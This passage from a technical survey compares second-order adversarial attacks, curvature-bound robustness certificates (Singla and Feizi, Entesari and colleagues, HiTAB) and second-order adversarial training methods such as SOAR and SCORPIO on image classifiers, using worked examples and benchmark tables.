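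In *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, Qian, Wang and colleagues step along H⁻¹g, which they approximate in a Krylov subspace. The step that maximises a quadratic model of the loss in a ball is different. It has components g_k/(μ − λ_k), with μ at least as large as the highest eigenvalue, so it gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves upward strongly, while H⁻¹g divides by λ_k and gives them less weight.

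The attack nevertheless did well in their tests. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept 42.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 40.6% under AutoAttack and 38.2% under the new attack. At the recommended precision, however, each step uses a subspace of 65 to 117 dimensions, and each dimension requires computing a gradient. The four steps they describe as enough would need roughly 260 to 470 gradients, compared with PGD's 20.

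Extra computation cannot explain the lead over AutoAttack, which also uses a lot of it. But AutoAttack was stronger against a ResNet-18 trained on the new attack's examples, where accuracy was 46.0% under AutoAttack and 49.3% under the new attack. The MNIST results are harder to trust because the PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored only 56% under PGD at 8/255, while the best attack on the *mnist challenge* network left 88% accuracy at a radius almost ten times as large.

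Beuzeville and colleagues use sequential quadratic programming to minimise the squared length of the perturbation, subject to the target class scoring at least as high as every other class. Each step replaces these constraints with linear approximations and adds the curvature of the scores to the objective. With one rival class, the objective's Hessian is I + H/μ = (H + μI)/μ, so the method solves nearly the same problem as the ball search.

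The attack takes 2,000 first-order steps and then about 20 with the full Hessian. On MNIST, those 20 steps account for nearly 16,000 of the 18,000 forward passes. ALMA, a first-order attack, used 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes in the same comparison. The next table gives the median l2 distance to a label flip for one small network trained in three ways.

| Training | Sequential quadratic programming | ALMA | DDN |
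|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Adversarial, l2 | 2.53 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 1.55 | 1.44 | 1.80 |

The second-order attack found perturbations 2% shorter than ALMA's on the ordinary network and 2% to 8% longer on the others, and it used nearly seven times as many passes in total. The 2% gain may not come from curvature, because the last phase also takes smaller steps. The Hessian would have added nothing if the network had the ReLU units usual for this architecture and the scores were logits.

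### Why repeated gradient steps usually keep up

The gradient at a nearby point x + d contains curvature information because it is approximately g + Hd, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian at x. On an exactly quadratic function, k steps of gradient descent from x therefore add up to a linear combination of g, Hg, …, Hᵏ⁻¹g. Lanczos builds the subspace spanned by these same vectors from one gradient and k − 1 Hessian-vector products, which takes about the same amount of computation. The second-order method finds the best combination within that subspace, and gradient descent usually finds a slightly worse one.

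On a real network, the first-order search can more than make up for this because it computes each new gradient at the new point, whereas the Hessian-vector products all describe the Hessian at the old one. If the curvature changes along the way, as it does in the four-unit network beyond the central strip, the new gradients reflect the change. In ReLU networks, only recomputing the expansion at new points can account for the creases.

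*Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020) uses the size of the third derivatives to bound the difference in loss between the perturbation chosen with the quadratic model and the true worst-case perturbation. It predicts that quadratic attacks will fool robust networks about as often as PGD does. For F and an l2 ball of radius r, applying the remainder bound at each of the two points gives a difference of at most L·r³/3. At a small radius, a better method can therefore improve little on a first-order search that has already found a point near the true minimum.

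To compare attacks fairly, we have to count passes through the network rather than steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) stops every attack at the same total number of forward and backward passes, then scores each one by how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any attack found. The benchmark covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks. A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025), lists four first-order methods as the consistent leaders on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD.

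An attack's measured performance can depend more on the software library than on the method. APGD, the adaptive version of PGD in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% of the best possible result on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. A difference of a few per cent between a new attack and older ones rerun for the same paper is therefore weak evidence that the new method is better.

First-order searches can also adapt their radius without an agreement ratio. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) adjusts the maximum perturbation size according to whether the current image is already misclassified, rather than how accurate a Taylor model is.

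### When curvature is worth its cost

Curvature information helps most where the gradient is nearly zero or points away from the important directions. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that adversarial training creates these conditions by flattening the loss around each image, and proposes an attack that estimates a second-order direction from random perturbations. Starting gradient descent from a random nearby point takes less computation and can also help, as in the four-unit network. Near a point with almost no gradient, each descent step of size α multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − αλ. Displacements along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues therefore grow exponentially, although this may take many steps if the curvature is weak.

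A quadratic model can also give a good direction when its distance is wrong. At margin 8 in the four-unit network, the label has not yet changed at the model's predicted flip, where F = 3.64, but no point at that distance from the origin has F below 3.57. Continuing in the same direction until the label changes gives a flip at distance 2.30, 1% further than the nearest one. This takes one Hessian and a few forward passes.

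Choosing the length of a step is the use of curvature that takes the least computation. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a method for fast adversarial training, compares the slope of the loss at the start and end of a one-step attack, using gradients that training already computes. If the slope falls by a fraction q over a step of length α, a quadratic model puts the highest loss at a step of length α/q. *SORA* fixes α at 0.02 in this formula and caps the step at 16/255, so the step is shorter than the maximum only when the slope falls by more than about 32%.

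On CIFAR-10, the rule set the step to its maximum almost throughout training, which suggests that the loss was close enough to linear for curvature to make no difference. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, the rule adjusted the step continually. Without it, the trained network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

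## Certificates from bounds on the Hessian

A quadratic model built at one image estimates the distance to the nearest label flip but cannot guarantee it, because the Hessian may change away from that image. A bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues over the whole region gives a certificate, a radius within which no perturbation flips the label. If no eigenvalue of F's Hessian is below −K anywhere in the region, F never curves downwards more sharply than a parabola with second derivative −K. This limit already accounts for any change in the Hessian, so the remainder that the quadratic model neglects no longer matters.

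### The simplest certificate

Take a straight path away from the image. F's slope along it starts at −‖g‖ or higher, where g is the gradient at the image, and falls by at most K per unit of distance. At distance t the slope is therefore at least −‖g‖ − Kt, and adding up the slopes from 0 to r gives

F ≥ m − ‖g‖·r − ½K·r²

where m is the margin. The label cannot flip while the right-hand side is positive, and it reaches zero at

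r = 2m ÷ (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2Km))

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived the same lower bound for the quadratic model of the loss, with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the image in place of K. Using K makes the bound valid for the network itself. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) computes this radius with K for every rival class and keeps the smallest.

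In the four-unit network, no eigenvalue of F's Hessian is below −8 anywhere, so K = 8. At margin 1, the certificate from the origin is 0.390, the same as the lower bound for the quadratic model. It is below the true distance of 0.516 because the formula combines the full slope, which is along x₁, with the full curvature, which is along x₂.

Leaving out the gradient term would make the radius invalid. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) tested a published formula that derives a safe radius from the flatness of the loss. According to the formula, no perturbation shorter than 0.0299 could raise the loss on one example by more than 0.0001, but a perturbation of length 0.01 raised it by 0.00232. The paper derives a valid radius from a bound on the Hessian of the loss with respect to the last layer's features. That Hessian never exceeds D²/4, where D is the largest distance between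 two classes' weight vectors. Converting this radius to pixel space also requires a proven limit on how fast the features change with the image.

### The dual problem

Singla and Feizi obtain a larger radius from the same K. The nearest flip is the shortest perturbation d with F(x + d) = 0. They drop this constraint and instead add F to the objective, multiplied by a number η:

D(η) = min over d of [½‖d‖² + η·F(x + d)]

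At any flip d, F is zero and the expression in brackets equals ½‖d‖². D(η) is the minimum of that expression over all d, so it is at most ½‖d‖², and every flip has a length of at least √(2D(η)). This bound holds for every η, and the η that makes it largest gives the dual value.

Computing D(η) is hard in general because F has many hills and valleys. The bound on the curvature removes this difficulty for small η. The Hessian of the expression in brackets is I + ηH, and for positive η its eigenvalues are at least 1 − ηK. For η up to 1/K none of them is negative, so the expression is convex and gradient descent finds its true minimum. (Singla and Feizi also allow some negative multipliers, but these matter only for images that the network already misclassifies.)

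Restricting η to this range may exclude the best multiplier, but a simple check shows when it has not. Let d* be the minimiser at the best allowed η. If F(x + d*) = 0, then d* is a flip whose length equals the lower bound on the length of every flip, so it is the nearest flip. If F(x + d*) is still positive when η = 1/K, the certificate remains valid but may be shorter than the true distance.

The method closely resembles the search within a ball, with 1/η replacing μ. The search within a ball required H + μI to have no negative eigenvalue only at the image. This method requires the same of H + (1/η)I everywhere, so its answer applies to the network and not just to the quadratic model.

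The dual value is never smaller than the simple root. The parabola m + g·d − ½K‖d‖² lies below F, so replacing F with it cannot raise D(η), and the parabola's dual value equals the simple root.

Computing the certificate can take about 600 gradients per image and rival class, because Singla and Feizi update η up to 30 times and take up to 20 gradient steps for each value. The result is a proof only if the gradient steps have converged, because any point other than the minimiser gives too high a value for D(η). Singla and Feizi report the length of d* as the certificate. This length equals the dual value when the check succeeds and is smaller, though still valid, when F is positive at d*.

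### Both certificates on the four-unit network

At margin 1 and for η up to 1/8, the minimiser is (η, 0) and D(η) = η − η²/2. D is largest at η = 1/8, where it equals 15/128, so the dual value is √(15/64) ≈ 0.484. The minimiser d* is then (0.125, 0), which has length only 0.125. F at this point is 0.875, so the check fails, and the certificate is 6% shorter than the true distance.

The dual value equals the quadratic model's prediction here because the network's curvature is greatest at the origin, so K equals the curvature the model uses. For every allowed η, the minimiser lies on the line x₂ = 0, where F and its quadratic model coincide. The two functions therefore have the same dual value, and for a quadratic function the dual value is the exact flip distance.

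The two numbers differ at other inputs. For the network with m = 4 and the starting point (0, 1), which lies outside the central strip, F is 1.35 and its second derivative in x₂ is only −0.57, although K is still 8. The minimiser reaches F = 0 at η = 0.082, within the allowed range, so the dual method finds the exact nearest point where the decision changes.

| Method | Origin, margin 1 | Origin, margin 8 | (0, 1), margin 1.35 |
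|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate | 0.243 | 1.940 | 0.327 |
| Simple root | 0.390 | 1.295 | 0.267 |
| Dual value | 0.484 | 1.409 | 0.334 |
| Quadratic model (no proof) | 0.484 | 1.409 | 0.332 |
| True distance | 0.516 | 2.276 | 0.334 |

The Lipschitz certificate in the first row uses no curvature. It divides the margin by the largest gradient norm anywhere, which is √17 in this network. At margin 8 it is better than both curvature certificates, because the parabola keeps getting steeper with distance while F does not. Entesari and colleagues show that, in general, the simple root is at least as large as the Lipschitz certificate ε whenever K ≤ 2(m − ‖g‖ε)/ε². At the origin of the four-unit network, this condition holds for margins up to about 3.2. Both radii are guaranteed, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

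### Bounding the curvature of a whole network

For real networks, finding K is the difficult part. The Hessian of F is a sum over hidden units of a_k·σ″(z_k)·b_k b_kᵀ (see "ReLU networks, whose Hessian is zero almost everywhere"). With a single hidden layer, a_k and b_k are fixed weights, and only σ″ depends on the image. For softplus, σ″ lies between 0 and 0.25, and for the sigmoid, between −0.096 and 0.096. Singla and Feizi set each unit's σ″ to whichever extreme makes its term most negative. The lowest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is a lower bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues at every image.

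For the four-unit network, this gives exactly −8. It also gives a possible curvature of ±0.25 along x₁, where the true value is zero, because it treats each unit separately and doesn't account for the cancellation within the first pair. The error is harmless here, but in a large network many such errors add up.

With more layers, a_k and b_k also depend on the image. Singla and Feizi bound b_k by multiplying the norms of all the weight matrices before unit k, and a_k by multiplying the absolute values of the weights after it. The resulting K is loose for several reasons:

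- It assumes that every unit has its greatest slope and its greatest curvature at once.
- It assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.
- Absolute values remove all cancellation between positive and negative weights.

Each extra layer multiplies these errors. The next table compares the proved K with the largest curvature measured at test images, averaged over pairs of classes, for sigmoid networks trained on MNIST. The last column gives the share of test images for which the check confirmed an exact nearest flip. Training penalized K in the networks with a positive penalty weight.

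| Layers | Penalty weight | Proved K | Measured curvature | Exact nearest flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 72 | 7.2 | 2.24% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0 | 3,295 | 19.2 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.97 | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0 | 343,582 | 87.0 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 2.7 | 0.66 | 19.53% |

Without the penalty, the proved bound K is 10 times the measured curvature with two layers and almost 4,000 times with four. Part of this gap may come from higher curvature away from the test images rather than from a loose bound. When the curvature term dominates, the simple root is about √(2m/K), so a K that is 4,000 times too large makes the radius about 63 times too small.

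ReLU networks need a different method, since setting K = 0 would leave out the creases, where the gradient jumps. For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi enclose each ReLU between two quadratic functions over the range its input can take, then find the nearest zero of the resulting quadratic lower bound on F. The average certificate for one MNIST network was 0.59, compared with 0.50 from CROWN, an established method that uses linear bounds.

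### Training for a small bound

K depends only on the weights, so Singla and Feizi reduce it directly during training by adding it to the loss, multiplied by a penalty weight. Their full method, curvature-based robust training (CRT), also trains on perturbed images. It finds the perturbations by solving a dual problem for the lowest F within a given radius. This problem is convex when its multiplier is at least K. With the penalty weights in the table above, this search found the provably worst perturbation of length 0.5 for every MNIST test image.

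The penalty on K limits the curvature of F at every input, whereas CURE penalises curvature only near the training images. The penalty on K therefore leads to a proof, but it is also more restrictive, because it penalises curvature in regions that contain no images.

The next table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate larger than an l2 radius of 1.58. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by 0.056. The CRT networks use softplus. For comparison, the table lists the better result at each depth from two other methods, CROWN-IBP and a convex relaxation called COAP. Singla and Feizi group both under interval bound propagation, which passes upper and lower limits for each unit from layer to layer.

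| Layers | CRT, certified | CRT, unaltered images | Best rival, certified | Best rival, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.79% | 98.68% | 44.96% | 89.49% |
| 3 | 57.78% | 97.43% | 44.74% | 87.77% |
| 4 | 53.19% | 95.60% | 44.66% | 90.17% |

CRT's advantage shrinks with depth, as expected given how loose K is. The deeper networks also needed a heavier penalty. At a penalty weight of 0.01, which was enough for two layers, certified accuracy was only 14.21% with three layers and 6.25% with four. At a radius of 0.5 the methods were much closer, with 95.5% for two-layer CRT and 91.38% for the best competing method.

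Without the penalty, curvature certificates are of little use beyond two layers. On ordinarily trained sigmoid networks with two, three and four layers, the average curvature certificate was 0.485, 0.069 and 0.005, compared with 0.284, 0.246 and 0.195 for CROWN. A penalty weight of 0.01 raised the curvature certificates to between 0.85 and 1.08 without adversarial training, while CROWN's rose only to between 0.33 and 0.41.

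Singla and Feizi compute the certificate against the runner-up class only. Another class may have a nearer boundary, so the certified accuracies may be somewhat too high. On the images they checked, certificates against the runner-up were on average smaller than those against a random class (1.55 and 2.00 for one two-layer network). The runner-up therefore probably has the nearest boundary in most cases, but these averages do not prove it for each image.

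### Layer-by-layer bounds and anchoring

Entesari and colleagues reduce the looseness by bounding how fast the Jacobian changes, one layer at a time. Suppose a network first applies g and then f, where g now stands for a group of layers. Its Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of f and g, and moving the image changes both factors. Adding the two effects gives

K of the whole ≤ (K of g)·(Lipschitz constant of f) + (K of f)·(Lipschitz constant of g)²

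Applying the rule repeatedly gives a bound for the whole network. This requires a Lipschitz constant for each group of early layers, which the product of the layers' norms estimates poorly. Entesari and colleagues get a better estimate by splitting each activation function into a linear part and a remainder. For example, the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting a line of slope ½ leaves a remainder whose slope is between −½ and ½. They then merge the linear parts of successive layers into a single matrix, which preserves cancellations that a product of norms would lose.

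The method applies directly to convolutional and residual layers. It also covers ELU networks, because it needs only a limit on how fast the gradient changes, not a second derivative at every point.

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the rule still holds without its Lipschitz factors. K is then at most the sum of the individual layers' K values, so each new layer adds to the bound rather than multiplying it.

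Entesari and colleagues also tighten K by anchoring it at the image x. The proof of the simple root compares the gradient at other points only with the gradient at x, so K has to bound ‖∇F(x + d) − ∇F(x)‖ ÷ ‖d‖ for that x rather than for all pairs of points. In the four-unit network, the anchored constant is still 8 at the origin but 4.65 at (0, 1), which raises the simple root at (0, 1) from 0.267 to 0.290.

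Another option is to bound the curvature only within some distance of the image. Singla and Feizi tried this on two-layer networks and raised the average certificate from 0.50 to 0.58 without the penalty, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 with it. Such a bound holds only within the chosen distance, so the certified radius cannot exceed that distance.

On CIFAR-10, Entesari and colleagues compared networks trained with a penalty on K with two Lipschitz-based methods, CRM and SLL, at l2 radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

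| Network | Training | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.7M parameters | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected, 4M | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| Lipschitz constant 1, 1M | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
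| | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The penalty raised certified accuracy at every radius. In the network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by four points and raised certified accuracy at the largest radius by five.

The same K can prove that a flip exists. After a step of length r straight against the gradient, F is at most m − ‖g‖r + ½Kr². If this bound reaches zero at some r, the label must have flipped within that distance, which Entesari and colleagues call an attack certificate. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy, they proved that 645 of the 10,000 test images have a label flip within a distance of 36/255, so robust accuracy at that radius is at most 49.74%. Ordinary certificates gave a lower bound of 47.16%.

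PGD gives a tighter upper limit of 48.46% for the same network. This limit is just as conclusive, since anyone can confirm a flip by running the network on the altered image. The true figure is therefore between 47.16% and 48.46%. The 1.3-point gap means the curvature certificate misses few robust images at this radius, at least on a network trained to have a small K.

### Keeping the exact Hessian

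The simple root uses the exact gradient at the image but replaces the whole Hessian with K. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, keep the exact Hessian as well and bound the remainder. Their method, HiTAB, is the first practical one to bound the Hessian's Lipschitz constant L for a whole network. If λ is the strongest downward curvature at the input, or zero if there is none, then

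F ≥ m − ‖g‖·r − ½λ·r² − L·r³/6

This is a closed-form version of the remainder-based safe radius in "A four-unit network worked by hand". It is at least as tight as the bound with K for r up to 3(K − λ)/L. In the four-unit network, that limit is zero at the origin because λ equals K there, and the new bound gives 0.365, less than the simple root's 0.390. At (0, 1) the limit is 1.8, and the new bound gives 0.316 instead of 0.267. Entesari and Fazlyab compute the Lipschitz, K and L bounds together and use the tightest.

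HiTAB was tested on a small tanh network with six inputs that controls a simulated quadrotor. The task was to bound the network's effect over a box of possible states, not to certify images. The baseline was the method from *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024), which uses a linear model and a bound on the Hessian. When a bound is too loose, the program splits the box and bounds each part separately. Halving a box's width divides HiTAB's cubic remainder by eight and the baseline's quadratic remainder by four, so HiTAB should need fewer splits.

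| Tolerance | Method | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Linear model with Hessian bound | 908,000 | 320 s |
| | HiTAB | 119,700 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Linear model with Hessian bound | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| | HiTAB | 434,800 | 531 s |

HiTAB needed far fewer boxes at both tolerances, but each box took about three times as long because the program computes a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue. At the stricter tolerance, the extra time cancelled nearly all of the gain. The approach is also hard to extend to images. Splitting each of six inputs in half gives 64 boxes, but splitting each of 3,072 pixel values in half gives 2^3,072. The bound on L also probably loosens even faster with depth than the bound on K, because it contains the cube of the early layers' Lipschitz constant rather than the square.

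None of these formulas covers the attention layers of a transformer. For these layers, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) studies a different kind of certificate, based on a convex relaxation whose error shrinks with the square of the radius. Halving the allowed error therefore reduces the radius at which the certificate is accurate enough by a factor of √2, compared with a factor of 2 for a certificate with first-order error. The paper also constructs an example with two attention keys in which the error is of second order, so a better analysis of the same relaxation could not improve the rate in general.

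### Scale compared with Lipschitz certificates and randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without bounding the network. Its smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p, above one half, no perturbation shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) changes the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and it holds only with high probability because p is estimated by sampling.

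The sampling requires up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image, according to *RRISE* (2026). *RRISE* therefore trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. The simple root needs only one gradient per rival class once K is known.

On small MNIST networks, CRT and smoothing give similar results. For networks with two, three and four sigmoid layers, Singla and Feizi report certified accuracies at a radius of 0.5 of 95.61%, 94.99% and 93.41% with CRT, and 93.75%, 94.00% and 93.68% with smoothing at σ = 0.25. They adapted smoothing to compare the correct class with only one rival class, as their certificate does.

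Smoothing also limits curvature. Singla and Feizi prove that the probability of a label under noise, as a function of the image, has second derivatives of at most 1/σ² in size. But using this bound as K in the simple root gives a weaker certificate than the standard formula. For p = 0.99 and a zero gradient, the most favourable case, the root gives 0.99σ, while the standard formula gives 2.33σ.

Lipschitz certificates require even less computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to be certifiable, notes that one forward pass is enough to certify an image when the network's Lipschitz constant is known. It adds that nearly every standard network without attention has such a constant, so the task is to build networks whose constant is known and small enough to certify useful radii.

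Lipschitz certificates now work at a much larger scale than curvature certificates. *LipNeXt* (2026) trained Lipschitz-based networks with about a billion parameters on ImageNet and improved on earlier certified accuracy by 8% at an l2 radius of 1 and by 3% at 36/255. The largest network that Entesari and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had 4 million parameters. Their results with SLL suggest a way to combine the two approaches, because layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 also keep K from growing multiplicatively with depth. An ImageNet network of this kind would need smooth activations, and certifying each image would require a gradient for every rival class that the Lipschitz certificate had not already ruled out.

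## Training on a local model, and how it fails

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss in a ball around each training image, and searching for that loss takes many gradient computations per update. Finding the maximum of a Taylor model takes less computation. For a linear model and an l-infinity ball of radius ε, the maximum is ℓ(x) + ε·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, so training on the linear model adds a gradient penalty like the one Yu and colleagues used. A quadratic model also includes the Hessian.

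Training can make the local model's maximum small by lowering the network's loss throughout the ball, which makes the network robust. It can also make the maximum small without making the network robust, by changing the network so that the local model no longer describes it away from the image.

### From a quadratic model to a penalty

*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) turns the quadratic model of the cross-entropy loss into a penalty. The model's exact maximum over an l-infinity box around the n inputs (n = 3,072 for CIFAR-10) is too hard to compute, so *SOAR* uses a computable upper bound instead.

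1. Enclose the box in an l2 ball of radius √n·ε, which is 1.74 at ε = 8/255.
2. Combine the Hessian and the gradient in one matrix M with n + 1 rows. The gradient fills the last row and column, and the corner entry is 1. If d′ is the perturbation with an extra entry of 1, the quadratic model equals ℓ(x) + ½ d′·M·d′ − ½.
3. The squared length of d′ is at most nε² + 1, so d′·M·d′ is at most nε² + 1 times the size of M's largest eigenvalue.
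4. Replace that eigenvalue with M's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is never smaller. Estimate this norm by the length of Mz, where z is a random Gaussian vector.

Apart from a constant, the penalty is ½(nε² + 1)·‖Mz‖. A finite difference of two gradients gives the Hessian's part of Mz, and one random vector per image is enough in practice.

The resulting bound is loose. At the end of training, the highest loss PGD found in the l2 ball was 20.2, compared with 7.0 in the box. Even if the loss is zero everywhere, the bound is nε²/2, about 1.5, because of the 1 in the corner of M. The fourth step is also not strictly a bound, because the paper equates the Frobenius norm with the average length of Mz, which can be up to 20% smaller.

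### Confident images escape the penalty

Ma and colleagues found a more serious problem by working through logistic regression, where F = w·x is linear and there are two classes. If p is the probability of the correct class, the quadratic model's highest loss within an l2 distance r is

ℓ(x) + (1 − p)·‖w‖·r + ½p(1 − p)·‖w‖²·r²

Both added terms contain the factor 1 − p, so the gradient and the Hessian of the loss both approach zero as the network becomes confident, and the penalty stops constraining w.

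Suppose that F = 10 at the image, w has length 10 and r = 1.74. A perturbation can lower F by 17.4, to −7.4, where the loss is 7.4, but the quadratic model's estimate of the highest loss is 0.008. Doubling w does not move the decision boundary. It raises the true highest loss to 14.8, while the model's estimate drops to about one millionth. Training can therefore lower the penalty by scaling up the logits, without making the network more robust.

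Scaling up the logits also causes gradient masking, because PGD follows the same vanishing gradient. Ma and colleagues saw this in a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10. To counter this, they expand the loss at a point where the network is less confident. They reach that point with one PGD step, which changes each pixel by up to ε/2, and the penalty then covers a radius of ε/2 around it. The next table compares the choices at ε = 8/255. The transferred perturbations come from PGD on a separate, undefended network.

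| Point of expansion | Average confidence | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 99.99% | 89.2% | 2.9% |
| A random nearby point | 99.98% | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| After one PGD step | 97.71% | 56.1% | 79.3% |

When the Taylor expansion was centered at the image, at least 97% of the test images were either already misclassified or could be misclassified by a perturbation within the allowed radius, but PGD on the network itself found few of these perturbations. The one-step remedy removed this extreme form of masking.

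### SOAR's accuracy at different radii

With the remedy, SOAR reached 56.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 42.9% for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. This apparent lead disappeared when the attack maximised a difference of logits. The table gives accuracy under the AutoAttack component that maximises this difference for each wrong class in turn.

| Radius | Adversarial training | First-order penalty | SOAR |
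|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 60.1% | 46.9% | 52.6% |
| 6/255 | 49.7% | 36.9% | 33.2% |
| 8/255 | 39.0% | 27.6% | 18.3% |

SOAR did better than the first-order penalty at a radius of 4/255 but worse at 6/255 and above, even though its accuracy on unaltered images was much higher (88.0% against 65.8%). The Hessian term helped at small radii but did not protect the network at the radius Ma and colleagues designed it for.

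Some gradient masking probably remained, because the gradient-free Square Attack left SOAR with 35.9% accuracy at 8/255, while AutoAttack's search on the cross-entropy loss left 53.4%. Ma and colleagues reply that masking cannot explain all of SOAR's apparent robustness, since gradient-free attacks did not bring accuracy to zero. Accuracy did stay above zero at 8/255, but at an l2 radius of 1.74, the size of the ball in the derivation, the attack on logit differences left only 1.0%.

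The finite difference may contribute to the failure. Its step has an l2 length of 0.01, which changes each pixel by about 0.05/255. In a ReLU network, a step that short mostly measures the curvature of the softmax.

### Two other second-order penalties

*Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* uses the quadratic model only to choose a perturbation. Its method, SCORPIO, takes up to three steps to search for the worst perturbation v under the quadratic model, then penalises the true rise in loss, ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x). Making the quadratic model inaccurate therefore doesn't lower the penalty unless it causes the search to find a harmless perturbation.

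SCORPIO is also nearly a three-step gradient attack, despite its second-order form. Each step needs ∇ℓ(x) + Hv, and the paper estimates Hv from the gradient at x + hv, with h close to 1. At h = 1, the estimated sum is exactly the network's gradient at x + v. At h = 1.05, the paper's l-infinity setting, it is 95% the gradient at x + 1.05v and 5% the gradient at x.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SCORPIO reached 48.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the margin, close to adversarial training's 49.9%, using fewer than half as many gradients. The paper's gradient penalty reached 7.1% and its version of CURE 22.4%. The published CURE networks did much better than that version, so SCORPIO's true lead over CURE is probably smaller. In the paper's attacks on trained networks, perturbations chosen with the quadratic model fooled robust networks slightly more often than PGD did, but fooled ordinary networks much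 less often.

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, penalise the gradient and Hessian of F itself, for every rival class. Derivatives of F don't shrink with confidence, so this avoids the failure in the logistic example. Their theorem puts any label flip at least as far away as the smaller of R and

F(x) ÷ (‖∇F(x)‖ + ½R·K)

where K is the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere within R. Training with proved curvature bounds controls K directly. Mustafa and colleagues instead assume that the Hessian at the image has about the same norm as the largest one in the ball. The penalty improved on a gradient penalty at larger radii on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but they tested nothing harder. On Fashion-MNIST it stayed behind adversarial training up to a radius of 4.

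### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Single-step adversarial training also uses the linear model. It computes the training perturbation with FGSM, then lowers the network's true loss at the perturbed image. This works as long as the true worst point is close by.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) documents a failure of FGSM training called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

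To see what had changed, they measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the box. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch, so gradients at neighbouring points had become almost perpendicular. A randomly initialized network has an alignment of about 0.85, which explains why FGSM training works at first.

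Whether training collapses depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training did not collapse at radii up to 6/255. Starting FGSM from a random point in the box extended this to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Training with two PGD steps also failed, at larger radii. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

### Bending between the image and the attack

A one-dimensional example shows how a network can match its local model at the image and still misclassify points inside the ball. Let r be the distance along the FGSM direction, in units of 1/255 per pixel, and let

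F(r) = 1 − 0.05r − max(0, r − 2) + 2·max(0, r − 4) − max(0, r − 6)

The three ReLU terms cancel beyond r = 6 and leave a dent between 2 and 6.

| r | Linear and quadratic models | True F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The label is wrong from r = 2.9 to r = 5.3. Both models are exact at the image and at r = 8, where FGSM training at 8/255 evaluates the loss, so the training loss does not reflect the misclassification between these points. Using a smooth activation to remove the kinks would make no difference, because the Hessian at the image would still be close to zero.

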